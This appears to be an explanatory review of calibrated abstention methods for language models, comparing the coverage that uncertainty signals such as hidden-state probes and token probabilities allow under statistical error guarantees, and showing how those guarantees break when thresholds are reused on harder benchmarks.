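| Model's overall error rate | Wrong answers given per 1,000 questions | Right answers given | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 480 | 4% |
| 50% | 50 | 300 | 14% |
| 80% | 80 | 120 | 40% |

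The formula uses only wrong answers, so it doesn't account for how many right answers will accompany them. The printed version may be a misprint that was not used in the code. If the code did use it, a 5% setting would have let through about 95% of wrong answers.

### How much coverage does each signal allow?

A valid guarantee is of little use if the system has to refuse almost everything to keep it. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) measured how much coverage different signals allow under the same guarantee, using seven open models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and about 37,000 graded solutions. The main test used GSM8K arithmetic problems, with 67 to 158 labelled problems per model for setting the threshold, which is a realistic number when experts have to grade each answer by hand.

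Balaji compared five signals, each turned into a score by logistic regression:

- **Token probabilities**, summarised by five statistics.
- **A hidden-state probe** of the model's internal activations.
- **The Jacobian lens**, which translates activations into words the model may be about to use and measures how these change between reasoning steps.
- **The logit lens**, a simpler translation of the same kind.
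- **The written steps**, represented by embeddings of their text.

The procedure used Clopper–Pearson bounds with up to 20 thresholds and $\delta = 0.10$. Balaji repeated it 1,000 times per model and signal with different splits of the data. The table averages the published coverage over the seven models, counting a split as zero coverage if no threshold qualified:

| Signal | Target: model's own error rate | Target: three quarters of that | Target: 10% |
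|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 33% | 10% | 4% |
| Token probabilities | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| Jacobian lens | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Logit lens | 8% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Written steps | 6% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The first target is lenient, since a system that answers everything would meet it. Coverage is still low because the procedure has to confirm from few examples that the target holds. To meet the second target, the system has to identify some of the wrong answers, and coverage falls much further.

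With the first target, the probe allowed more coverage than token probabilities or the Jacobian lens on all seven models. Balaji tried to reconstruct the probe's score linearly from 119 features of the other signals and of solution length. The reconstruction averaged an AUROC of 0.63, against 0.75 for the probe, so the probe appears to contain extra information, though a more flexible reconstruction might recover more of that information.

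Much of the difference in coverage comes from how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, because the procedure uses only the order of the scores. Across the seven models, coverage followed AUROC, which measures this ranking, more closely than it followed model accuracy. In a simulated case with a 16% error rate and a 12% target, an improved procedure covered half the answers with about 500 labelled problems when AUROC was 0.76, but could not do so with 3,000 when AUROC was 0.66.

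The improved procedure chooses its candidate thresholds using separate training data. It starts with one that should accept enough answers to pass, then tests lower ones in order and stops at the first failure. Because the order is fixed, every test can validly use the full $\delta$. At three quarters of the model's error rate, average coverage over the three main signals rose from 5% to 16%.

Balaji also found a weakness in how researchers report these guarantees. When no threshold qualifies for a calibration set, the procedure counts as having succeeded, because a system that refuses everything makes no errors. If a procedure may fail 10% of the time but finds a threshold only 5% of the time, every threshold it finds could exceed the target error rate without violating the guarantee. In one simulation, the standard procedure found a threshold for only 0.5% of calibration sets. The error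 rate exceeded the target for 52% of those thresholds, though typically by only about an eighth, and the overall failure rate was below 0.3%. A developer needs to know how often the procedure finds a threshold as well as how often it fails overall.

### What happens when the questions get harder?

All of these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Balaji tested what happens otherwise by applying thresholds set on GSM8K to science questions (ARC-Challenge), commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA) and logic puzzles. The target was again each model's error rate on GSM8K. The results for Qwen2.5-7B with the probe, whose target was 22%, are typical:

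| New benchmark | Error rate on all questions | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 11% | 35% | 11% |
| CommonsenseQA | 19% | 41% | 17% |
| StrategyQA | 27% | 42% | 26% |
| Logic puzzles | 41% | 39% | 40% |

The system refused more than half of the questions on each benchmark, but the answers it gave were hardly more accurate than if it had answered every question. Across 72 combinations of model, benchmark and signal, selective risk exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new benchmark was harder than the target, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. Whether selective risk stayed within the target depended mainly on how difficult the questions were. The probe lost its advantage here, with selective risk above the target in 14 of its 15 harder cases, compared with 12 of 15 for token probabilities.

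Changing how the system chooses its answers can also break the guarantee. Balaji had two models generate up to 32 solutions and keep the highest-scoring one, but used a threshold set on single solutions. For Qwen3-4B with the probe, selective risk rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. Setting the threshold on solutions chosen the same way restores the guarantee, but coverage then fell to 0.5% or less in three of the four main cases.

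Even when the overall mix of questions stays the same, a system can meet its target error rate on average while making far more errors on one group of questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a system calibrated on equal numbers of easy and hard questions. If it answers equal numbers of both and gets 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones wrong, it meets a 10% target overall, but not for someone who asks only hard questions.

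### Reusing a threshold on another benchmark

Shen also tried to certify a threshold on stated confidence for each small model and benchmark, using the same 200 calibration questions as for the temperatures and $\delta = 0.05$. At a 20% limit on selective risk, only three of the 22 combinations qualified: Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on ARC-Challenge, and Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA. None qualified at 10%.

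Shen then took thresholds set on ARC-Challenge for five of the models and applied them to TruthfulQA. (Only two of these could have been certified thresholds, since the other three models had none.) All five exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Shen repeated the test after rescaling confidence with a separate temperature for each benchmark. Each of the last two columns gives coverage, then selective risk:

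| Model | Error rate on all TruthfulQA questions | Reused threshold | Reused threshold after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.8% | 99.8% / 30.8% | 100% / 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.5% | 99.8% / 21.3% | 100% / 21.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 49.3% | 95.9% / 49.6% | 97.9% / 49.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 58.8% | 14.4% / 50.6% | 0% / – |
| Gemma3-12B | 32.9% | 99.4% / 32.6% | 34.8% / 20.9% |

Four of the five thresholds accepted nearly every question, so selective risk was almost the same as the model's overall error rate. These thresholds had worked on ARC-Challenge largely because the models made fewer mistakes there.

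Rescaling came close to meeting the risk limit in one case, Gemma3-12B on TruthfulQA. The model's confidence was far too high, and lowering it made the old threshold reject about two thirds of the answers. Selective risk fell to 20.9%, slightly over the limit. Rescaling helped because the model's confidence ranked its answers moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.640.

Llama3.1-8B's AUROC was 0.519, so rescaling its confidence scores could not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For Gemma3-4B, the temperature of 57.8 moved confidence so close to 0.5 (0.95 became 0.51) that no answer reached the old threshold.

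Qwen2.5-14B had an AUROC of 0.629, but it needed a new threshold because rescaling left every answer above the old one. When Shen chose a new threshold using the 200 TruthfulQA calibration questions, the model answered 43.6% of the test questions with a selective risk of 14.2%. For the other four models, the same number of labelled questions yielded no certified threshold on TruthfulQA, so a system that required this guarantee would have to refuse every question.
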